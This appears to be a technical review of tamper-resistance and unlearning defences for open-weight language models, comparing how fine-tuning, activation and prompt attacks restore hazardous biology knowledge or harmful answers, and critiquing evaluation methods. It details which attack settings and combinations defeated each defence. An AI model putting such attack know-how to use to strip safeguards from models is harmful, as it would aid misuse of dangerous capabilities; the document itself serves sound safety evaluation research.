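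In their tests, the RMU model's score depended heavily on the scoring rule. Only 37% of its replies began with a valid letter. Counting the other replies as wrong gave a score of 14.3%, excluding them gave 38.7%, and scoring by letter probabilities gave 30.2%. The model may have given valid replies mainly where unlearning had done the least damage, so the 38.7% does not prove that it retained hidden knowledge on the other questions.

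TAR stayed between 27.6% and 31.0% on all ten rewordings Jang and colleagues report for it. They add that its general ability had fallen, so part of this apparent robustness may come from damage to the model.

### Contaminated data and a second model

On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that biology material had contaminated the retain set's instruction-following part, which consists of requests and replies. They then trained a second model without that material. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing the first model, and say the developers released the second independently.

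The contamination would have protected some of the biology knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove. If the instruction data used the same layout as the chat format, the contamination may also explain why the knowledge came back in that format, but neither team tested this.

The second model no longer had the weakness. Its letter scores ranged from 24.3% to 28.1% over the four prompt formats, and reading its full replies did not raise them. But it had become much worse at harmless biology. GPT-4o wrote 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and Qi and colleagues checked them and put them to the model. The replies were often nonsense. When asked to define enzymes, the model produced word fragments in several alphabets and bits of program code, then repeated "1." over and over.

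They measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the measuring model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The undefended model's replies had a perplexity of 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. These correspond to a typical probability of about 26%, 20% and 6% per token.

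The 16.4 figure comes from the format that suited the second model best. In the other three, its perplexity was 45.0, 59.0 and 91.6, while the undefended model's never exceeded 6.0. But perplexity measures fluency rather than truth, and can miss some kinds of damage. For example, a broken reply that repeats itself endlessly can get a low score because repetition is easy to predict.

### How a damaged model can pass for a safe one

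A model too damaged to make sense of biology questions can get the 25% on WMDP-Bio that its developer hopes for. In a test of written answers, gibberish counts as wrong and the score can fall further still. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance and a useless model, so they report MMLU scores as well. But testers usually score MMLU from letter probabilities too, so a model can do well on it without writing a sentence. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests:

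| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
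| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR lowers the model's MMLU score by about ten points but removes nearly all of its GSM8K score, so MMLU alone understates the loss of usefulness. GSM8K prompts include five worked examples, and the scorer looks for a final number after a fixed marker, so a model can lose marks for ignoring the format even if its arithmetic is right. Formatting errors explain at most some of the wrong answers, because Qi and colleagues found that the outputs were often nonsensical.

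The table favours TAR because it shows the better result from prompts with and without the start token. With the token, the second model scored 0.1% on GSM8K and 0% on HumanEval. Yet on MT-Bench, the token raised its rating from 2.3 to 5.3. The model can still hold a basic conversation, but no single prompt format gave its best result on every task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison of defences, partly because earlier tests had found this kind of damage to performance.

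The last two rows show a different side effect. Both TAR models answered many more harmful requests outside biology than the original Llama 3 did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the models forget some of their refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can. A developer who tested only biology would not have noticed that the model had become less safe in other areas.

A model may also have learned to avoid a subject, which a multiple-choice test with four options can't show. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model picked it 12.4% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and one unlearned with NPO 94.2%. *Leak@k* interprets the NPO result as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but also notes that the NPO model often writes gibberish. Avoidance or damage to the model could produce the same results, so the fifth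 option can't show whether the knowledge remains.

### Right answers without the questions

WMDP-Bio also has a weakness that inflates scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right. When they gave three large models the four options without the question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends three months before the test came out.

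All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been correct on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust set.

Their other remedy is a fill-in format. The prompt contains the question but not the options, and the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. Averaging over tokens keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. Because the model cannot compare the options, it cannot pick the odd one out. Questions with answers such as "Both A and C" do not suit this format, and excluding them left 1,076 usable questions.

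| Model, without any biology defence | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Both remedies have flaws. The robust set still contains some shortcuts, since Llama 3.3's results imply that it answered about 34% of those 868 questions correctly from the options alone. The fill-in format is hard even for models that know the subject, so their scores are closer to those of models that are guessing.

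These results weaken the evidence from the chat template. Always choosing the longest option would score about 45%, and the first TAR model scored just above that, so it may have regained some skill at spotting likely answers as well as some biology. The study by Qi and colleagues predates the robust set and does not separate the two. The scores above 60% that they reached by fine-tuning are harder to explain this way, since even a 70-billion-parameter model scored only 54.7% without seeing the questions.

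Shortcuts also make a score of 25% look suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for two models, which scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the full test. A fluent model that only lacks the knowledge should probably score close to that. TAR's second model scored well below that in every format, which suggests that its training disrupted how it handles such questions. TAR's entropy loss could produce such scores even if the knowledge remained in the weights.

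A low score could also come from too little training on multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model and one of the filtered ones on about 99,000 practice questions on other subjects. Both gained only about two points on the robust set, so a lack of practice did not explain the gap between them.

The test questions may not match the forget set either. *SHRED* (2026) looked for long words from each correct answer in the text the models were supposed to forget. For cybersecurity, only 46.1% of answers had even one such word there. The figure for biology was 92.9%, but many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore erase the forget set completely and still leave a high WMDP score, because the model had learned the answers from other text.

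### Checks to ask for

An evaluation should report WMDP scores in several prompt formats, at least with and without the start token and the chat template, alongside the undefended model's score in each. Feng and colleagues recommend a full table of results across formats. For a chat model, the table should include written answers and the share of replies that contained no usable answer. Results on the robust and fill-in questions would show how much of a score depends on shortcuts.

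Usefulness tests should require the model to generate text. Mathematics, programming and harmless questions from the same field as the forget set would have exposed the damage in TAR's second model, and unrelated harmful requests would have exposed its weaker refusals. The developer should run these tests before any attack, to measure how much the defence itself degrades the model, and the tester should repeat them afterwards. Otherwise, the safeguard could appear to have withstood an attack that only wrecked the model, as some attacks on TAR may have done.

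## Many defences under the same search for attacks

Developers test their defences in different ways, so nobody can rank the defences by comparing scores from separate papers. Results for RMU, one of the older unlearning methods, vary widely between tests. On Llama models with 8 billion parameters, attacks raised RMU's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 49.8% in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. In the 2025 TAR paper, attacks raised it to 64.9% on average, and the most damaging one raised it to 71%. The two groups started from different versions of Llama and attacked with different data. A new defence that ended at 55% would look weaker than RMU if compared with the 49.8% result, but stronger if compared with either of the other two.

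The number of attack runs also affects how strong a defence appears. Suppose two defences are equally weak, and each run has a one in ten chance of breaking either of them. A team that makes five runs has a 41% chance of finding a break, while a team that makes 40 has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). The team that makes fewer runs is therefore more likely to report that its defence held.

A fair comparison applies the same attacks, number of attempts and test to every defence and to an undefended model. Several groups ran such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. The groups differed in how hard they searched for attacks, and in whether they attacked models released by the defences' developers or models they built themselves.

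### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 1,600 passages from the biology part of the WMDP forget set. They saved every model at eight points during training and added the TAR model that its developers released, which made 65 models. They ran eleven attacks on each one. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by pruning weights, altering activations or fine-tuning.

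Four of the eight methods were gradient difference, RMU, RepNoise and TAR. A fifth combined RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's activations during training so that the safeguard has to work despite this. ELM trains a model to write as if it did not know the subject. Representation rerouting (RR) pushes the internal states that dangerous topics produce into unrelated directions, and PB&J removes directions in the activations that matter for the forget set but little for other text.

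To pick one model per method, Che and colleagues defined a score:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy − drop in usefulness) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

Each method's score is the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy minus the drop in usefulness, divided by 0.45. A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. Usefulness is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on the conversation test MT-Bench and a quarter each on MMLU and AGIEval, another multiple-choice test. RR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, so it scored 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy by 0.42 but usefulness by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

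| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
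| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The unlearning score is measured before any attack and is a poor guide to durability. ELM had the second-highest score, yet tampering restored all of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Plain RMU ranked fourth but resisted attack best among the six methods that left the model reasonably useful, although its accuracy still more than doubled.

Only TAR resisted the attacks, but its model could barely write. It scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for that reason. The prompt format may explain part of the low score, because the score depends heavily on the start-of-text token. The fine-tuning attacks were short, at 50 steps or fewer, whereas Qi and colleagues needed 1,000 steps to push TAR above 60%.

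The other methods failed much faster. A single full-parameter step on 64 passages from the retain set raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This is further evidence that such methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

According to the abstract, fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, but in the published settings, four of the nine fine-tuning runs took 25 or 50 steps. This discrepancy does not affect the one-step result.

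A developer could also object that the rebuilt defences differ from the originals. Che and colleagues trained their own TAR models with 200 rounds of 16-step simulated attacks, while TAR's developers used 750 rounds of 64 steps. But the TAR model in the table has almost the same scores as the developers' release, which was also in the pool. RepNoise's developers have a better case, since they designed it to protect refusals and the testers adapted it to unlearning.

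Some of the testers had a stake in the defences. Rosati had led the work on RepNoise, Gandikota had led ELM, and Casper had helped develop LAT. This makes the study less independent than that of Qi and colleagues, but the results do not make any of the three defences look good. RMU with LAT ended 7 points higher than RMU alone. In a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper said that LAT had helped but had not solved the problem.

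### How well one attack predicts another

Testing a new model would take less work if a few attacks could stand in for all eleven. Che and colleagues put the results into a table with one row per model and one column per attack, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that can be combined to roughly reproduce the table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with the roughly 27% expected if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable.

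The figure probably exaggerates the regularity. Most of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs rather than separate defences, and snapshots from the same run naturally resemble one another.

The success of one prompt attack predicted the success of others well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Results for attacks that fine-tuned on biology text varied much more, even among themselves. Resistance to one prompt attack is therefore fair evidence of resistance to another, but such evidence is weak for fine-tuning attacks, as TAR's failure against LoRA had already shown.

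Fine-tuning can, however, give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Prompt attacks do not give a similarly cautious estimate of what fine-tuning might achieve. RR reached 28% under the best prompt attack but 66% under tampering, so a developer who tested only prompts would have badly overrated it.

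An attack's success on WMDP-Bio also poorly predicted the attacked model's performance on the institute's own test of dangerous biology skills. A safeguard's failure on WMDP-Bio does not show how useful the attacked model would be for other biology tasks.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine published versions of Llama 3. Developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests, and all eight were vulnerable to tampering. The fine-tuning runs took between 2 and 16 steps.

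### Forty attempts per attack

Che and colleagues fixed the settings of each fine-tuning run in advance. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched for damaging settings instead. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of which used LAT. Casper was also a co-author of this paper.

The benchmark has nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one alters its internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. The testers ran each of the eight fine-tuning attacks 40 times per model, for a total of 6,720 runs. Search software chose the settings for each run based on earlier results. It could vary the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule and the prompt format.

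From each set of 40 runs, the testers discarded those that broke the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy and kept the most harmful of the rest. They needed this limit because without it, in an earlier version of the paper, the most harmful run on one defended model, Llama-3-8B-ReFAT, had cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 0%.

Even with the limit, this search pushed every model above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt.

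The true worst cases may be even higher. The search software optimized only for harmfulness, and the testers applied the usefulness limit afterwards, so some of the 40 runs were wasted on settings that ruined the model. The search settings also do not include a warm-up, although a longer warm-up was part of the schedule that Qi and colleagues used to defeat TAR. On the other hand, the highest of 40 scores is always partly luck. This affects defended and undefended models alike, so it should matter less when comparing them.

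Low scores did not always mean stronger safeguards. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 after harmful attacks and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84, but they refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Ordinary models differed more when the testers imitated accidental damage, by fine-tuning on harmless text, than when they attacked deliberately. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the harmless fine-tuning left Qwen3-8B with an average score of 0.34 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with between 0.41 and 0.62. Under the worst attacks, Qwen3-8B reached 0.87 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.88. A company choosing a model to fine-tune might reasonably care about the differences after harmless fine-tuning, but the choice of model makes almost no difference to a determined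 attacker.

### What TAR's lower score cost

Among the five defended models, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model. But the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Guessing scores about 0.10 because the questions have ten options, so TAR had removed roughly three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

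Some of this loss came from formatting. In the earlier version, where TAR scored 0.16, 22% of its replies did not give the answer's letter, which the prompt had asked for. When another language model judged the full replies, the score rose to 0.24. The other defended models scored at least 0.40, so formatting does not explain most of TAR's loss.

The usefulness limit also depends on each model's starting score. An attack on the undefended model had to leave it with a score of about 0.40, but an attack on TAR only had to leave it with about 0.16, so an attacker who broke TAR would get a much less capable model. In the earlier version, Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro on 140 questions, so the permitted drop for TAR was about two questions, which made the limit very sensitive to chance.

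TAR was less harmful partly because it refused more requests, not only because it was a weaker model. After harmful attacks, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The other four defended models refused between 9% and 13%, about the same as the undefended model. TAR's 38% is only an average, however, and a developer has to weigh this partial resistance against the loss of most of the model's measured ability.

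### Seven defences rebuilt on three models

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None withstood the full search. A bad rebuild could fail where the original would have held, so they tried to confirm that each rebuilt defence had some effect.

| Defence | Main idea | Result of the testers' check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limits how much one harmful training step would help the attacker | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
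| Triplet, or CRL | Groups the internal representations of harmful prompts together, so that the model cannot answer them in detail | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into text that the model finds more predictable | StrongREJECT after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons linked to safety and not to general tasks | No benefit, even with the original code |
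| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that harmful training degrades the model | Held against 10 examples; general ability fell after 50 or 100 |
| T-Vaccine | Trains safety-related layers while disturbing their input | 7% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful |
| TAR | Trains against simulated attacks | StrongREJECT after five attacks averaged 0.717, against 0.760 without the defence |

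These checks rule out the simplest objection for most of the defences. The rebuilt T-Vaccine did better than its developers had reported, giving 7% harmful answers instead of 15%. SDD needed a learning rate 40 times higher than the published one before it had much effect, which suggests that the testers tried to make it work. RSN-Tune is harder to judge because it showed no benefit in either version of the code, so its failure in the full search adds little evidence.

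After training with the rebuilt version of CTRL, the model's MMLU-Pro score dropped sharply because the model kept repeating an answer from the worked examples in the prompt. The same thing happened when the testers trained on the ordinary data without CTRL's rewriting, so the dataset probably caused the drop.

Several of the defences had narrower aims than resisting any attacker who has the weights. Triplet's developers designed it to resist attacks on the prompt and its internal representation. RSN-Tune is meant to prevent accidental loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning. The full search shows that a developer cannot use these methods to support a claim of resistance to deliberate fine-tuning, but it does not refute the narrower claims.

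### The case for defences that stop weaker attacks

The same benchmark provides some evidence in the defences' favour. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened attack of 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On one model, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack.

Training for 64 steps at the benchmark's usual batch size of 16 would process 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. This is a reasonable model of a company that collects customer conversations for fine-tuning and misses a few bad ones. It could also describe someone trying to slip harmful examples past a fine-tuning service's filter. A drop from 0.56 to 0.07 would be valuable in either case.

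The result is still favourable to Booster, because the testers chose its settings with a search of up to 30 runs and judged each run by how well the defended model withstood the weakened attack. A developer rarely knows the attack so precisely in advance. More importantly, someone who has downloaded the weights does not have to keep 98% of the data harmless or stop after 64 steps. A developer could honestly claim that Booster protects a particular model against short fine-tuning runs with a small share of harmful data, but would have to state both limits.

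### How Triplet lost its lead

The assessment of Triplet changed between versions of TamperBench. In a summary on its *Saad Hossain* page on 5 February 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that helped build the benchmark, called Triplet the strongest of the alignment-stage defences, which developers apply in safety training before release. An ICLR workshop abstract by Hossain and colleagues also described Triplet as often the most robust defence and the one that best preserved ability. The later version of the paper concludes that current alignment-stage defences "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps".

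The favourable verdict relied on averages. In the earlier version, the Triplet model averaged 0.52 over the harmful attacks, compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. In the worst case, its score was only 0.01 lower than the undefended model's, so the worst-case results already showed no useful protection.

The attacks in that version were also fairly mild. The LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, and the jailbreak-tuning attacks mixed 2% harmful data with 98% harmless data. In the later version, the harmful attacks trained on 1,350 examples, all harmful, and the search could also vary the prompt format. Triplet's average refusal rate after the earlier harmful attacks was 38%, compared with 15% for the undefended model. After the later ones, it was about the same as the undefended model's 10%.

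The testers changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which change removed Triplet's advantage. A side experiment on an undefended Llama 3.1 model suggests that the amount of data matters. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, while adding other optimisers to the search made no difference.

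### Scoring the whole attack

A model that holds out for 400 steps and one that fails almost at once can end an attack with the same score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they calculate

score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general accuracy

where general accuracy is the mean of three multiple-choice tests. They then combine the scores over the whole run into one number, which the published values suggest is an average.

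Suppose two defended models keep a general accuracy of 60% throughout. Each starts with a WMDP-Bio accuracy of 30%, for a score of 0.42, and jumps to 70% when its defence fails, for a score of 0.18. If one fails at step 400 and the other at step 100, their average scores are about 0.37 and 0.23. Testing only at the end would give both 0.18. Multiplying the two parts also penalises a defence that keeps WMDP-Bio accuracy low by ruining the model.

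The test covered eleven models, including three defended versions of Llama 3:

| Model | Score over the attack |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no tamper defence (highest) | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tamper defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR (lowest) | 0.145 |

The table gives TAR's published score; the paper's text has 0.161. The gap to the other models is much larger than this discrepancy.

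LAT's lead over the undefended model is too small to be good evidence that LAT helps. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the lead. The undefended model was also a newer version of Llama than the one LAT was applied to. RR scored worse than the undefended model, but the testers used a version that its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, then scored it on biology knowledge. That version had never unlearned the knowledge, so the result does not count against RR as an unlearning method.

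The top score has a similar problem, because it went to Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence. A model can score well because it knew little dangerous biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's carefully selected synthetic training data may explain the result, but they do not test this. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester needs to compare the same model with and without it.

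TAR averaged 0.917 on the safety part, which implies that it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. This is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Its general accuracy averaged 14%, while Qi and colleagues had measured 55% on MMLU for the same released model by reading the probabilities of the answer letters. TamperTest may therefore have mainly measured whether TAR could still answer in the required format.

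The attacks also resembled those used in TAR's training. They updated every weight with AdamW at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, one of the two rates in TAR's simulated attacks, and the testers did not search for better settings. Checking every 100 steps is also too coarse for weaker defences. Che and colleagues undid several in a handful of steps, long before TamperTest's check at step 100.

### Harmful answers without fine-tuning

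All these comparisons depend mainly on fine-tuning, and some defences try to make fine-tuning backfire. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in 2025, is meant to ensure that training a model on harmful answers also damages its general ability. It compares two gradients, one for the loss on harmful answers and one for the loss on harmless ones:

cosine similarity = (g(harmful) · g(harmless)) / (length of g(harmful) × length of g(harmless))

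The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM's training pushes it towards −1. When an attacker then takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on harmful answers, the loss on harmless text changes by about

−η × (g(harmful) · g(harmless))

If both gradients have length 2 and a cosine similarity of −0.5, and η is 0.01, the harmless loss rises by 0.02. Repeated steps should leave the attacker with a compliant but broken model.

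This mechanism does nothing if the attacker never takes such a step. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM and TAR with known attacks that require no fine-tuning. The most effective one gave these results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from BeaverTails:

| Model | Harmful answers before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
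| No added defence | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

SEAM made the model safer before the attack but did little to reduce the danger afterwards. TAR appears much stronger. Both defences lowered the model's MMLU score, from 68.0% without an added defence to 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR.

The figures after the attack are a best case for the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack and counted a question as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer. When they chose one variant in advance by testing on other questions, SEAM still gave harmful answers to 58% of the questions, but TAR did so for only 6%, barely more than before the attack. The attack is therefore a practical threat to SEAM, but against this copy of TAR it worked only for someone willing to sort through many replies.

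The 26% success rate against TAR is not a dependable estimate of how vulnerable it is. In a separate experiment in the same paper, also with Llama 3.1 8B and BeaverTails, the same type of attack succeeded on 83% of questions for TAR, 98% for SEAM and 99% for the model without an added defence. The paper describes a different set-up for this experiment, and the higher rates for all three models suggest that the test was harsher overall, but TAR's rate more than tripled.

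The testers rebuilt the defended models themselves. They trained both TAR and SEAM on the conversation data that TAR's developers had used for refusal, so SEAM's data differed from the original. For TAR, they simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while its developers had used 64 for the biology model. SEAM's developers could fairly ask for the tests to be repeated on their own models.

Kuo and colleagues also ran an ordinary fine-tuning attack on five defences in the second experiment. It produced harmful answers to 76.6% of questions without an added defence, 75.8% with RepNoise, 73.4% with SEAM and 71.8% with Booster. Only Vaccine, the method from which T-Vaccine derives, and TAR lowered the rate substantially, to 56.8% and 50.4%. These rates come from one attack rather than a search for the strongest, so they probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

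The same paper proposes its own defence, ART, which trains a model against the attack that had broken SEAM, so ART's developers had an interest in showing that existing methods were inadequate. However, their results for ART are modest. Combining it with TAR lowered the success rate of the attack without fine-tuning from 83% to 67%, and that of the fine-tuning attack from 50.4% to 43.0%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another test from 2026, found similar weaknesses in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and in SafeLM, a model whose developers had built safety into its original training. Both models gave substantially more harmful answers without further training.

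SEAM and TAR were both built to resist fine-tuning, so these attacks fall outside what their developers promised. But Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards that suppress harmful answers will stay vulnerable to attacks that need few resources as long as the model retains the knowledge behind those answers.

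## Filtering training data and the claim of 10,000 steps

The defences discussed so far start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered most dual-use biology, meaning biology that can serve both medicine and weapons. They reported that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to at most 5,000 steps, and later lowered that to 500.

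### How the filter works

The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP forget set. It flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. The "strong" version drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase (500 billion tokens) and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text (50 billion tokens). The "weak" version does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps about half of them.

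O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but a developer cannot add this defence to a finished model without retraining it from scratch. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs was $476,000.

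| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust questions | WMDP-Bio, fill-in questions | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, both filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They did better on the robust multiple-choice questions, which still contain some shortcuts. Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR had lowered its model's MMLU score by about ten points. But the four general tests only require a model to choose an answer or predict a word. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, so nobody knows how well a chat model filtered this way would write.

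### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge by training the model on a few related passages, as Łucki and colleagues did with the RMU model. If a model has never learned the facts, the attacker has to teach them.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to know 1,000 facts and has text covering 50 of them. If an unlearning method has suppressed all 1,000, training on the 50 may bring back most of the others. If the facts were instead filtered out of the training data, so that the model never saw them, it should learn only the 50 and whatever it can work out from them. Training a filtered model on harmless text should therefore teach it none of the facts, and training it on hazardous text should teach them only gradually.

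The difference is a matter of degree, because no filter catches every document. A filtered model also keeps its general knowledge of biology, which makes the missing facts easier to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first prediction by fine-tuning their filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models' WMDP-Bio scores did not improve. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the same training to unfiltered models defended with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting, the defence quickly stopped working. The training could evidently revive suppressed knowledge, so the filtered models probably had little to revive.

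### What the models withstood

The main attack made two passes through the WMDP forget set, with 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens in each step and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times on each model, twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The data strongly favored the attacker, since the forget set includes papers used to write the WMDP test questions.

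The paper plots the results as curves averaged over the four runs and gives no table of final scores. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that every model's score rose. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end.

The post defines a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its WMDP-Bio score stays below that of the unfiltered model after the attack. This is a much weaker condition than the one TAR's developers reported meeting, in which the score stays close to guessing. The post adds that filtering is meant to hold back attackers who have little data and should not be expected to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

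The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable, so the test could show only a small difference between it and the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the robust questions, it started about nine points above the filtered models, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about two points from chance alone. Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.6% on the same questions. Filtering the training data for a model of that standard would show more clearly how much knowledge an attack can restore.

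### Attacks that got through

On multiple-choice questions, changing the models' internal activations worked better than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a single disturbance, applied at five layers, that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly. It was "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on other multiple-choice questions, but it failed on the fill-in questions. They suspect that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which is plausible because fitting a disturbance to 32 questions doesn't supply the answers to the others.

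Filtering was also weaker than circuit breaking when the prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this weakness.

A more basic problem is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Without the abstracts, the filtered model did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking still limited performance when the abstract was provided, because it disrupts how a model processes the subject wherever the information comes from.

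The two defences therefore complement each other against an attacker who changes only the prompt, but they do not stop one who also changes the weights. Fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the knowledge that filtering left out. No model in the study resisted this combined attack.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right text could simply read it, so the model adds little. This holds for their test, whose questions they designed to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. The argument is weaker for someone who needs help understanding and combining several difficult papers, which the test does not measure.

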